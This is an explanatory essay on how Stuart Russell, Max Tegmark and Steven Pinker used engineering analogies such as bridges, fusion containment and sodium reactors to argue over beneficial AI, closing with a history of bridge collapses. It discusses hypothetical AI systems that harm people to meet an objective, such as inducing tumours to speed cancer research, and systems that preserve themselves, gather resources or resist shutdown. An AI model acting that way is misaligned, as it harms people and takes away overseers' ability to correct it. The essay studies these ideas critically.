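# Bridges, fire and nuclear reactors: engineering analogies in the case for beneficial AI

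## What were the comparisons with engineering meant to show?

Around 2014, a number of computer scientists, physicists and philosophers began to argue that research on artificial intelligence (AI) should aim to make systems beneficial rather than more capable. By beneficial, they meant that people can expect a system's actions to achieve what people want. Two of the best-known advocates of this view were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Both explained it by comparing AI with bridges, fire, nuclear weapons and nuclear reactors. Sceptics then drew the opposite conclusion from the same or similar examples.

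### The trouble with objectives

The comparisons all stem from a worry about an AI system's objective, meaning whatever its makers build or train it to bring about. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner minimises the cost of a journey, and a reinforcement-learning system, which learns from rewards and punishments, maximises its total expected reward. This works well for chess or Go, where the rules define winning. Outside games, somebody has to write down everything that matters, and Russell thinks people have very little chance of doing so completely and correctly. He points to stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two.

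His favourite example is a machine with a single instruction, to find a cure for cancer. In the NZ Herald's account, the machine quickly reads the medical literature and forms hypotheses. Testing them requires people with tumours, and more test subjects would produce an answer sooner, so the machine induces tumours in everyone. It does this without malfunctioning or intending harm. A human researcher told to cure cancer would assume many unstated limits on what may be done to people, but the machine's objective contains only what somebody put there.

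Russell gave the general form of the problem in 2014, in a comment reproduced by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people who care about one of those may hate the result. Suppose the objective is to speed up cancer research, and *s(x)* is the speed of the research when *x* people carry tumours. If *s* rises with *x*, even slightly, the best value of *x* is the whole population, because harm to those people doesn't lower the score. Subtracting a penalty for each victim may bring the best *x* down to zero, but it repairs only that one omission. A system has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its score, so the danger is to things people value that are also useful for its objective.

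The milder examples are easier to believe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to start, imagined a household robot that finds no meat in the kitchen and cooks the cat. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) includes a real case from a researcher who often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped in the street. The car was avoiding contact with a moving object, as programmed, but the object was something like a plastic bag in the wind. Its objective was incomplete, though the only harm was a delay in traffic. The case for serious worry therefore depends on the further claim that a more capable system has more ways to reach its objective, and so more ways to harm whatever the objective omits. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would also try to keep itself running and acquire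 resources, because both help with nearly any task, and that its effects on humanity could be irreversible.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker told Russell that the cancer machine was absurd. In their conversation, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he said that nobody designs even a stupid artefact around one goal. Cars, for example, have brakes, mufflers and catalytic converters. In his view, a system that pursued one goal regardless of every other effect would be plainly unintelligent. Russell replied that engineers have worked with multiple goals for decades and that adding goals changes little. Several goals still combine into one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking goes wrong wherever the list of goals is incomplete. He also thought Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish",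 which assumes the behaviour that somebody still has to work out how to build.

Pinker is surely right that no one would commission the machine in the story, and Russell calls his example an illustration of how badly people judge the consequences of innocent-looking goals. They disagree about whether designers would notice the omissions in time. Pinker expects designers to test a system before they give it control of anything important. Russell doubts that anyone can list in advance what matters under conditions nobody has imagined, especially when the system can also come up with unimagined actions.

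Russell's own remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *If We Succeed* he proposes machines that pursue human objectives but are uncertain what those are and learn about them from what people do and say. Such a machine has some incentive to let a person switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted. The proposal has large gaps, many of which Russell lists himself. One is that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would see someone lose at chess and conclude that he had wanted to lose.

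### How the movement formed

Russell's 2014 comment was part of a debate over *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that the website Edge had published that November. News reports of warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had prompted the essay. Lanier liked the algorithms and had worked on some of them, but he objected to the mythology around them, which he compared to a religion with superintelligence as its deity. He also thought that fear of AI distracted people from more immediate dangers. If cheap assassination drones ever spread, he wrote, the problem would be the drones, and it would hardly matter whether teenagers or an algorithm had sent them.

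Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", used the history of nuclear physics to argue that an expert may declare something impossible only hours before someone thinks of a way to do it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that superhuman AI was centuries off. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, warned that hoping to get power from the transmutation of atoms was "the merest moonshine". The next day, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons while crossing a road near Russell Square in London. In March 1939 Szilard demonstrated neutron-induced fission in uranium. He later wrote that he went home with little doubt that the world was "headed for grief".

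The story of Rutherford and Szilard shows only that a leading expert can be wrong about his own field. It can't show how often that happens, because people forget the dismissals that held up. Szilard had his idea within hours of Rutherford's remark, but the laboratory demonstration took another five and a half years. Russell didn't claim much more than this. He said that none of it proved AI would be the end of the world, and that a convincing argument was enough to justify concern without a proof. He wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and he didn't ask for any regulation of basic research. He thought AI researchers could come to see this goal as part of their ordinary work, as fusion researchers see containment.

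Tegmark set up the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and its first conference, the movement's founding event, ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) traces the conference to his New Year's resolution to stop complaining about things he wasn't trying to fix. It dates the resolution to 1 January 2015, the day before the conference began, so either the date is wrong or the planning was already well under way.

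The guest list mattered more than the resolution. The scientific organisers named in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) included all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. They excluded the press and promised that nobody's remarks would be shared outside the conference without permission. One session was about whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement of AI by AI, was science or fiction. Others covered jobs and legal liability for self-driving cars, which gave people who had no patience for the speculative question a reason to come.

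Leaders of AI research in universities and companies, along with legal, economic and risk experts, then signed an open letter calling for the "robust and beneficial" development of AI (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). The letter came with a list of research priorities. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. Two years later the institute gathered many of the same people at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. The first made beneficial rather than undirected intelligence the goal of AI research, which is close to what Russell had asked for on Edge.

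### Whom it had to persuade

AI researchers were the people who could change the goal of AI research, but many of them took talk of danger as an attack on their field. They had some grounds for this, because newspapers so often illustrated the subject with the robot from the *Terminator* films that Russell told journalists he wouldn't talk to them if they used the picture. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reviewed the dispute for policymakers and found critics attacking film plots that almost no serious author defended; serious authors worried about machines indifferent to people, and hardly at all about malevolent ones. There was also hostility towards people who warned of danger. Eden records that an American think-tank had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" and "innovation killers".

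A politer version of the charge came from inside the industry. According to Russell, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, among others, argued that anyone who is against AI is against safer cars and better medical decisions. Russell thought this ridiculous, because the people it was aimed at were not against AI, and several had spent their careers building it. Still, he needed a way to talk about catastrophe that engineers wouldn't hear as an insult. Comparisons with engineering let him present concern about failure as something good engineers already do.

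### How to test an analogy

A comparison can be diplomatic and still be a bad argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out how philosophers judge whether an analogy is a good argument. Someone who argues by analogy reasons from a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. In the arguments about beneficial AI, the source might be a bridge, and the target is AI. The two are alike in some known ways and unlike in others, and the source has further features that nobody has yet established in the target. The person making the argument picks one of these features and concludes that the target probably has it too, or at least that the possibility is worth investigating.

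A case from pharmacology shows how the parts of an argument from analogy work. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's and made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. The compounds were not identical, and nobody knew whether meperidine relieved pain, but Schaumann guessed that it would. His guess was reasonable because the similarities were plausibly connected to pain relief. A drug's structure affects what it does in the body, and the curved tails suggested that both drugs were doing something similar there. If he had noticed only that both were white powders, he would have had no reason to expect meperidine to relieve pain. The analogy gave him a reason to test it, and tests on animals and then on people established that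 it was an effective painkiller.

An analogy therefore needs more than a number of similarities, and philosophers have tried to say what else it needs. In the 1960s Mary Hesse set three conditions. The two cases must share observable properties, those properties must be causally connected in the source with the feature one wants to carry over, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Her first two conditions are probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, without knowing of any causal link between those properties and the attraction. Paul Bartha later loosened the requirement, so that the arguer must say how the similarities and the further feature are connected in the source, causally or otherwise, and there must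 be no good reason to think that the same connection fails in the target.

Nobody has found a formal rule that sorts good analogies from bad ones, and the philosopher John Norton argues that nobody will, because each inference depends on facts particular to its case. Judging the analogy between bridges and AI therefore requires looking at how engineers actually keep bridges standing. How close the analogy must be also depends on what it is meant to prove. A loose likeness can support the modest conclusion that AI could fail in ways its designers should look for, but a far closer one would be needed to conclude that AI will probably cause a catastrophe.

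### Three different jobs

Russell and Tegmark used their comparisons for three purposes, and the arguments are easier to follow if one keeps them apart.

- **Bridges:** safety is part of the work, because staying up is part of what people mean by a bridge, and Russell wanted beneficial behaviour to be part of what they mean by AI.
- **Fire and nuclear weapons:** people learned to handle fire by making mistakes with it, but Tegmark argued that some technologies are powerful enough for a single mistake to leave nobody in a position to correct it.
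- **Reactors:** a nuclear engineer who names a failure mode, a specific way in which a design can go wrong, is not against electricity, and in the same way a researcher who names one in AI is not against AI.

These claims are independent. Someone might agree that an engineer who worries about a reactor's safety isn't against electricity, and still expect AI to allow plenty of second chances. The claims also depend to different degrees on how closely AI resembles the technology it is compared to. The argument from fire and nuclear weapons works only if AI resembles a technology whose failures can't be repaired. The argument about reactors concerns the motives of people who criticise a design, so it could be sound even if AI had almost nothing in common with a reactor.

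## What does the bridge comparison claim, and how did it become an argument against worry?

Russell made the bridge comparison in an interview, and Steven Pinker repeated it in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article he adapted from the book, Pinker quotes Russell as saying, "No one in civil engineering talks about 'building bridges that don't fall down ..." According to Pinker, Russell also said that AI that is beneficial rather than dangerous is simply AI.

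Pinker doesn't name the interview there, nor did he when he repeated the sentence to Russell in 2020. The most likely candidate is one that *Science* published in July 2015, although that is uncertain. The date would fit, because Russell had drafted the open letter on robust and beneficial AI that January, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for a share of Musk's money, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Interviewers wanted to know what he thought researchers should do differently, and the bridge sentence is a short answer to that question.

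### Containment in fusion research

The idea behind the bridge comparison goes back at least to 14 November 2014, when Russell replied to Lanier on Edge in *Of myths and moonshine*. In the passage that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reproduced, he saw cause for optimism if people understood that aligning machines with human values is "an intrinsic part of AI", just as containment is an intrinsic part of modern nuclear fusion research.

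Fusion power requires a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms, at about 100 million degrees. No solid wall could hold it, so many designs use magnetic fields. If the plasma touches the wall, it cools and the reaction stops. A fusion power station can't work without containment, so nobody has to persuade fusion researchers to work on it. Physicists had already released fusion energy without containing it, in the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s. This may be why Russell wrote of "modern" fusion research, which still needed a way to contain the energy.

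Russell used the comparison again in the slides for a talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, to answer the charge that people who worry about AI are Luddites. He asks whether fusion researchers are Luddites too if they point out the need for containment. He also lists a favourite objection of sceptics, that worrying about superintelligent machines is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He answers that the situation is like spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. Breathable air has the same role in this argument as containment in a reactor or a bridge's ability to stay up, because builders who leave it out haven't built what they set out to build.

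With AI, though, the omission is much easier to miss. A collapsed bridge is visibly useless, and so is a reactor whose plasma has touched the wall. The cancer machine in Russell's example does find a cure, so it succeeds by the only measure its makers gave it, and the harm comes from what they left out. A developer can therefore neglect the part Russell calls intrinsic and still have a product that works and sells, at least for a while. This is probably why AI researchers needed to be told about that part, while fusion researchers don't need to be told about containment.

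### From bridges to AI

Taken literally, the bridge sentence is an observation about how civil engineers talk. Getting from there to a conclusion about AI takes several steps, which Russell left to the listener:

1. People want a bridge so that they can cross it, and a bridge that falls down has failed as a bridge.
2. Civil engineers therefore treat keeping the bridge up as part of designing it.
3. People want AI so that it will achieve what they want, and AI that harms them has failed as AI.
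4. AI researchers should therefore treat making AI beneficial as part of their own work.

Step 2 is a claim about a profession, and engineers needed a long time and many collapses to make it true. The argument about AI mostly concerns steps 3 and 4. Someone could stop at step 3 and treat it as a definition, so that a harmful system doesn't count as successful AI. Step 4 is a norm about what AI researchers ought to do. Changing "should" to "will" turns it into a prediction that they will take care of safety, much as civil engineers do.

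The definition doesn't protect anyone, though it is hard to object to. If "bridge" meant only a structure that stays up, no bridge would ever have collapsed, but people would still have died when the structures they were crossing fell. Calling harmful systems unsuccessful AI, or refusing to call them AI, doesn't change how many of them people build.

Russell's other writing best fits reading the comparison as a norm. In 2014 he was optimistic on the condition that people came to see alignment as part of the field. The title of an AI Alignment Forum post, *Stuart Russell: AI value alignment problem must be an "intrinsic part"*, changed his "is" to "must be", which seems a fair paraphrase. In his slides, Russell describes his proposal as "not just AI" but provably beneficial AI, and one of his closing questions is whether "we" can change the way AI defines itself. He would have had no reason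 to write either line if beneficial AI had already been simply AI.

Russell also made some predictions. He told Quanta Magazine that there was a huge economic incentive to get a machine's values right, since one or two household robots that cooked the family cat would be enough to put customers off. This resembles Pinker's view, but Russell then asked whether values good enough for a household robot would still be good enough as systems became more intelligent, or whether somebody would have to keep fixing the remaining flaws. He said he didn't know. The incentive he described also works only on failures that customers notice and survive before they buy the next model.

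In 2023 he told TIME that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. But he was more optimistic on balance than a decade earlier, because scientists' warnings and the recent advances had made governments willing to listen.

One can hold the norm and consistently doubt the prediction. Doctors ought to wash their hands between patients, but for much of the nineteenth century most of them didn't. The prediction follows from the norm only if AI researchers will accept the norm and those who accept it will be able to do what it requires. Incentives can help a good deal with acceptance, but they don't guarantee a solution. Alchemists, for example, had every incentive to make gold and still failed.

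### Pinker's use of the sentence

In the chapter that Popular Science excerpted, the bridge sentence comes near the end of a long argument. Pinker thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, humans often want to dominate one another because natural selection was a competition, and a machine that somebody designed needn't have that desire. He also thinks intelligence is a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of its own domain, and not the magic substance these people imagine can solve every problem. He argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, and that a faster processor doesn't make the results of those tests arrive any sooner.

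He then turns to the worry about objectives. In the stories he cites, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require designers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world untested, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. He argues that weighing conflicting goals against each other is what intelligence is, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He adds that engineers develop AI in increments, as they do any other technology, design it to meet many conditions, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it afterwards. He then presents the bridge sentence as an expert's confirmation.

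Pinker uses the sentence as both a definition and a prediction, and the definition makes the prediction look more certain than it is. If "AI" means a system that gives proper weight to everything people care about, then AI is beneficial by definition. But developers build whatever their methods produce, and somebody still has to show that the result will fit that definition.

Pinker's point about motivation also weakens his conclusion. If being smart isn't the same as wanting something, a machine can understand that people don't want to drown and still give their drowning no weight when it decides what to do about the dam. His argument therefore also needs the claim that designers will put the right goals in, which Russell disputes.

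Pinker is right that a machine able to rewire brains would know what somebody meant by "kill the light", so stories in which a machine causes disaster by taking an instruction too literally are weak. But Russell's worry about omitted variables doesn't depend on any misunderstanding.

### Did Pinker misquote Russell?

Phil Torres, a writer on threats to human survival who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, attacked *Enlightenment Now* in the online magazine Salon. One charge was that Pinker had misrepresented people he quoted, and Torres had contacted some of them to ask about this. Pinker replied in 2019 in a letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who posted it on his blog, Why Evolution Is True.

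Pinker had, for example, quoted the writer Eric Zencey as saying that apocalyptic thinking is seductive because it makes one's own life seem historically important. Zencey stood by the remark but added that being seductive "doesn't make it wrong". Pinker replied that he had used such quotations as apt sayings and hadn't attributed any position to the people he quoted. He could have put the thought in his own words and left Zencey's name out. His defence seems reasonable in Zencey's case, since he used the quotation only to show that apocalyptic thinking is seductive, and Zencey agreed with that. Pinker said much the same about a line from a *New York Times* article declaring humanity "screwed", which he had used to introduce a passage on fatalism.

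The bridge sentence is not among the quotations that Pinker defends in the letter. His dispute with Torres over Russell was about whether Russell belonged in Pinker's list of experts who dismissed the threat from AI. Torres objected that Russell did worry about badly designed systems. Pinker answered that Russell, in the same article, had said there were reasons for optimism and had given five ways people would manage the risks.

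The charge of misleading quotation, at least as Pinker answered it, doesn't cover the bridge sentence, though it could have. The defence of the Zencey quotation works less well here. Pinker introduces the bridge sentence with "As AI expert Stuart Russell puts it", directly after saying that AI is like any other technology, and follows it with "he notes", so readers will naturally conclude that Russell agrees with him. Russell probably did say the words, and he didn't disown them when Pinker later quoted them to his face. He may even have said that beneficial AI should be simply AI, since he had been urging something close to that since 2014. But he urged it because he thought AI researchers weren't yet working that way, which readers wouldn't learn from Pinker's passage.

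Pinker also made a sharper complaint in the letter. He wrote that he respected Russell as a researcher but that Russell, like others who spread fear of AI, performs a "two-step", first imagining an outlandish technology with no obvious safeguards and then pointing out that it must have safeguards. Pinker argued that nobody would build such a technology without them, and gave the safety guard on his own food processor as an example.

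This would be a fair complaint if the safeguards for AI were as obvious as the one on a food processor. An engineer knows to keep fingers away from the blades and knows how to do it. Russell claims that nobody knows how to specify the equivalent safeguard for a very capable machine. Pinker also took Russell's five reasons for optimism as evidence that the fears had been ill-conceived from the start. This inference is worse, because someone who expects to avoid a danger by taking precautions hasn't conceded that the precautions are unnecessary.

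### One goal or a thousand

Pinker and Russell debated this in June 2020 on a Future of Life Institute podcast. Pinker quoted the bridge sentence and this time drew the conclusion himself, saying that AI that avoids idiocies such as the cancer experiment is just AI, not AI with extra safeguards. Russell challenged the assumptions Pinker had attached to the sentence, including the claim that no engineer gives a system only one goal, but didn't address the sentence itself.

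His reply, that many goals still amount to one ranking of possible futures, is easier to follow with some symbols. Suppose the designers score each possible future on *n* things they care about, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, and give each a weight, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ. The system then chooses the future with the highest total:

*U* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

Russell used the colour of the sky as an example of a value that a designer would leave out. People don't list it among human values because nobody is proposing to change it, but many would be upset if the sky turned orange with pink stripes. Two futures that differ only in the sky have the same *U*. If striping the sky would raise any one of the *g*'s, even slightly, and lower none of the others, the system chooses the stripes. This is true whether *n* is one or a thousand. Russell thought that even a designer who included a thousand terms would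 probably leave out a million more.

Pinker kept saying that the scare stories all involve a single goal, which Russell kept calling a red herring. Russell's argument was the stronger one, but it proves less than he suggested. It shows that a long list of goals can fail, but not that it fails as often or as badly as a short one. A machine whose objective includes human life and health may still spoil the sky, but people would survive.

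Russell objected that Pinker's definition of "intelligent" included good behaviour, so Russell talked about powerful optimisers instead. Without the word "intelligent", Pinker's claim becomes a prediction that nobody will give power to an optimiser with a bad objective, and Pinker later said roughly that.

Pinker also disputed the idea that any intelligent machine would want to survive. He noted that his iPhone doesn't fight back when he drops it in the toilet, and that a bee will die to sting an intruder if that serves the colony. Russell replied that he knew of no serious thinker who expected machines to have a will to dominate. His own concern was that a machine would preserve itself as a means to other objectives. He had written in his slides that it's hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead. Neither of Pinker's examples counts against this, because the bee's death helps protect the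 colony and an iPhone doesn't plan anything. The examples do show that not all complex systems try to preserve themselves, but Russell hadn't said that they all do.

### Testing

Pinker relied heavily on testing. He wanted people to test "the living daylights" out of any system before they let it control anything, and he described this as Russell's own point about bridges. Russell thought it very optimistic to suppose that anyone could test a system more powerful than the human race in this way, when engineers can't reliably test ordinary software. His example was Intel's Pentium chip. Intel had checked the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault in the circuitry that produced wrong answers in some cases. (Russell remembered it as a fault in multiplication. The well-known Pentium bug, which came to light in 1994, was in division.)

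A rare fault can easily get through so many tests. If it shows up in a fraction *p* of cases, and the testers try *n* cases at random, they miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. A fault that affects one case in ten billion has about a 90% chance of going undetected in a billion tests. A chip is also easy to test, since the inputs are numbers and everybody agrees on the right answers. Russell said that getting comparable confidence in a very capable AI system would require simulating the entire world and all the ways the system might use it to achieve its objective.

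Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input, would have found the Pentium fault. Russell hoped for something like this in AI, which is why he spoke of "provably" beneficial systems. In 2015 he explained to Quanta Magazine how a proof might extend to the physical world. For an air traffic control program, engineers would write a deliberately cautious description of how aircraft move, in which they can accelerate only within certain limits, and then prove that no two will collide. The proof applies to real aircraft as long as they stay within those limits.

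Russell acknowledged that AI was not close to this. He said it would be fairly easy to prove that the program that had just learned to play Atari games could never change its goal of raising the score, because it acts only inside the game and can't reach the mechanism that produces the score. A machine with a robot arm might be able to reach it, and proving that it never would is harder. The proof is harder still for a program that can rewrite itself. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, and if a system could turn itself into any program, nobody could prove that all its possible successors would behave. Russell didn't know how far this would matter in practice. By 2020 he was saying that control engineers, who try to prove things about a machine and its surroundings together, succeed only in very simple cases.

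Pinker didn't dispute the Pentium example. But Russell's argument is nearly as much of a problem for his own proposal, a machine that is uncertain about human objectives. If testing falls short and proofs exist only for simple systems, it isn't clear what would show that such a machine was beneficial. Russell admitted that his proposal has failure modes too. One is that anything the machine does will affect what people want, and nobody has worked out which of these changes would be acceptable.

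Pinker then made perhaps his best point, that if the world is too complicated for designers to foresee what a system will do, it must also be too complicated for the system to outwit everyone without setbacks. The system can't predict how billions of people will react, and it has to learn about the physical world through experiments that can't be rushed. Russell agreed with some of this, and said it was complete nonsense to think a machine could predict what a person would be saying at a given moment a century later. But the designers have the harder task, because they have to rule out every harmful course of action, while the system needs to find only one that works. Pinker's point therefore makes flawless world conquest less believable, but it does little to show that designers will catch their mistakes.

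Russell also wanted to show that a bad objective can cause harm before superintelligence exists. He borrowed the computer scientist Danny Hillis's idea that the fossil fuel industry can be thought of as an AI system that maximises profit and ignores its other effects on humanity. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Pinker's account is more natural, but it hardly conflicts with Russell's, because damage that nobody has to pay for is left out of the industry's objective.

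Russell's other example was an online exchange with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun said that one would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell mentioned click-through, the rate at which people click on what an algorithm shows them. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped optimising for that years ago and, when Russell asked why, said it had been the incorrect objective.

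This is Russell's account of the conversation, and he gave it in his closing statement, when Pinker could no longer reply. If it's accurate, it counts against the prediction that competent engineers will get objectives right before they deploy a system. Facebook had plenty of competent engineers, and its algorithms affect what billions of people read. Pinker had also suggested that people build tools for specific problems and leave general goal-driven systems alone, but an algorithm that selects posts is such a tool, and Russell stressed how simple these algorithms are. On the other hand, Facebook noticed the mistake and changed the objective, which is roughly how Pinker says technology improves.

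### Sodium and killer gerbils

The argument about failure modes came closest to the meaning of the bridge sentence. Russell's example was a nuclear reactor cooled by molten sodium, which reacts violently with water, and there is water on the turbine side of the plant. An engineer who asks what would happen if the two met, and whether the explosion could rip open the containment, isn't breaking any rule. Russell said that the safety culture Pinker was relying on consists of people asking such questions. A field that hoped to solve the problem without mentioning it would be more like the party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

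Pinker agreed that failure modes should be anticipated, and allowed that he had perhaps overestimated the AI community's common sense. But he didn't think flooded towns and compulsory cancer experiments belonged in the same category as a sodium leak. He said engineers discuss how a system could fail, whereas these were speculations about how the human species might end.

I think a sodium engineer would have some sympathy with him. The chemistry is in the textbooks, and an engineer can trace every step from a cracked pipe to a broken containment. Russell's cancer story is badly incomplete as failure analysis because it lacks such a chain of steps. It doesn't explain how the machine gets power over everyone's bodies, or why nobody stops it after the first hundred tumours.

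Russell answered that the stories have another use, as counterexamples. When somebody claims that a simple objective, such as making everyone happy, removes the danger, somebody else finds a way to satisfy it that nobody would want, and people have to think harder about what they meant by "happy". Moral philosophers work the same way, and nobody accused G. E. Moore of being naive when he objected to defining the good as pleasure. Russell invited Pinker to write out the correct objective for a superintelligent machine in his next paper, so that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others could look for ways it would fail, but Pinker didn't accept the invitation. The stories work well as counterexamples to proposed objectives, but they provide little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

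On likelihood, Pinker complained that people who worry about extinction multiply a minute probability by an almost infinite loss, which can justify any expense. He asked whether humanity should also take steps against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding billions of such gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether this was a good idea. His reply answers the charge that the danger is arbitrary, but it doesn't settle how much talent should go to AI rather than to climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, which Pinker brought up several times. Russell said only that he wasn't asking anyone to stop working on climate change.

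Russell also gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, and his forecast was milder than Pinker may have expected. He didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought there would probably be early warnings, and that people would respond by working out how to make AI safe or by restricting its development. He compared himself and Pinker to two people who both expect sunny weather but disagree about how to make sure of it. Pinker thought ordinary engineering practice would be enough and that warning about catastrophe distracted from it. Russell thought AI didn't yet have such a practice and that people would have to talk about failure modes to create it.

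Neither of them had much evidence about what AI researchers would have done if nobody had warned them. Russell mentioned a letter by a former president of the field's main professional association, who wrote that five years earlier everyone had thought Russell was nuts, and that he had turned out to be right. This is one colleague's recollection, and Russell was quoting praise of himself. But if it's roughly correct, AI researchers in 2015 did not regard this kind of safety as simply part of building AI.

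## What keeps bridges standing, and how much of it does AI have?

Russell's sentence about bridges describes civil engineers today. Between the 1840s and 1940, some of the most respected engineers in the world built bridges that fell down, and much of what now keeps bridges up dates from the inquiries that followed.

### Four collapses

In the 1840s British railway engineers often built in cast iron, which is strong when squeezed but much weaker when pulled. Foundries rarely cast beams longer than about 30 feet, so for wider gaps engineers joined beams end to end and added wrought-iron tie rods as a backup. Robert Stephenson's bridge over the River Dee used such girders to span almost 100 feet. The government's inspector disliked the design but passed it in 1846, more or less admitting that he did so because many similar bridges were standing. In May 1847 workers spread five inches of ballast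 over the timber deck, partly to stop sparks from locomotives setting it alight. The bridge collapsed under the next train, killing five people. According to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*, the most likely cause was the rods, which pulled on the girder off-centre and compressed its top edge until it buckled sideways. The ballast also contributed to the collapse. A royal commission then investigated the use of iron in railway bridges.

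Thomas Bouch's bridge over the Tay at Dundee, finished in 1878, had no unusually long spans. During a storm in December 1879, its highest girders fell into the river, along with a train carrying 75 passengers. Bouch had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what may have hit the bridge that night, and the court of inquiry blamed weak cross-bracing. Researchers who later enlarged photographs of the wreckage found many broken fastenings, which suggests that passing trains had already shaken the structure loose. Engineers kept building truss bridges but designed them for much stronger winds. Bouch lost the commission for the Forth Bridge, and his successors built a massive cantilever there, intended to make its strength visible.

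After the Forth Bridge made cantilevers fashionable, one was planned over the St Lawrence near Quebec. In 1900 its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which would make it the longest in the world. Nobody recalculated the bridge's weight until much of the steel was ready, and the main sections turned out to be 18 to 30% heavier than the designers had assumed. Cooper accepted the extra stress, although he had already allowed higher stresses than earlier engineers had. In the summer of 1907 the members under the greatest compression began to bend. One bend grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in less than two weeks. While the engineers argued about whether the steel had arrived bent, some workers stayed at home because they were worried.

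Cooper was ill in New York and never visited the site while the steel was going up. On 29 August he telegraphed the contractor's office to add no more load. The managers met late that afternoon and decided to wait until morning. The bridge fell at about the time their meeting ended, and 11 of the 86 workers on it survived.

The royal commission found that engineers didn't yet know enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically, but could build a safe one by using considerably more metal. The second Quebec Bridge weighed two and a half times as much as the first. Its centre span fell during construction in 1916, killing 13 more people, but the bridge opened in 1917 and still stands. The first bridge's collapse prompted large-scale tests of compression members and better specifications. UNC Charlotte links it to the founding in 1914 of the body now called the American Association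 of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the US bridge code.

Wind destroyed several early suspension bridges. John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and added diagonal stays to his own bridges to limit their motion. Twentieth-century designers thought the stays were unnecessary and left them out, and through the 1930s they made decks narrower and thinner. Several of these bridges moved in ways nobody expected, and engineers added cables without agreeing on where they should go. In November 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, then the third-longest suspended span, broke up in a wind of 42 miles an hour. Its designers hadn't considered how a moving deck and the air around it can reinforce each other's motion. Afterwards engineers began to test models of long suspension bridges in wind tunnels.

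Engineers usually calculate correctly for the dangers they have thought of. Better arithmetic would have made much difference only at Quebec, and even there the commission thought the columns were defective whatever the bridge weighed. Scheer wrote of modern failures in *Failed Bridges* (2010) that there is "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation".

### A failure every thirty years

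The dates of these collapses are 28 to 33 years apart. Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed this out in 1977, after a study that covered 143 accidents, according to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*. In 1970 steel box girder bridges, a newer type, had fallen during construction in Wales and Melbourne, which extended the series. Sibly and Walker thought that engineers develop each new form of bridge cautiously, aware of the limits of their methods. It works, so others copy it and make it longer or lighter, and over time engineers forget the assumptions behind the original methods. Eventually an effect too small to matter in the earlier bridges brings down a larger one. The engineer has followed accepted practice and, in Sibly and Walker's words, "simply extended the design method once too often". They wondered whether knowledge was being lost between generations of engineers, but allowed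 that the thirty-year interval might be a coincidence.

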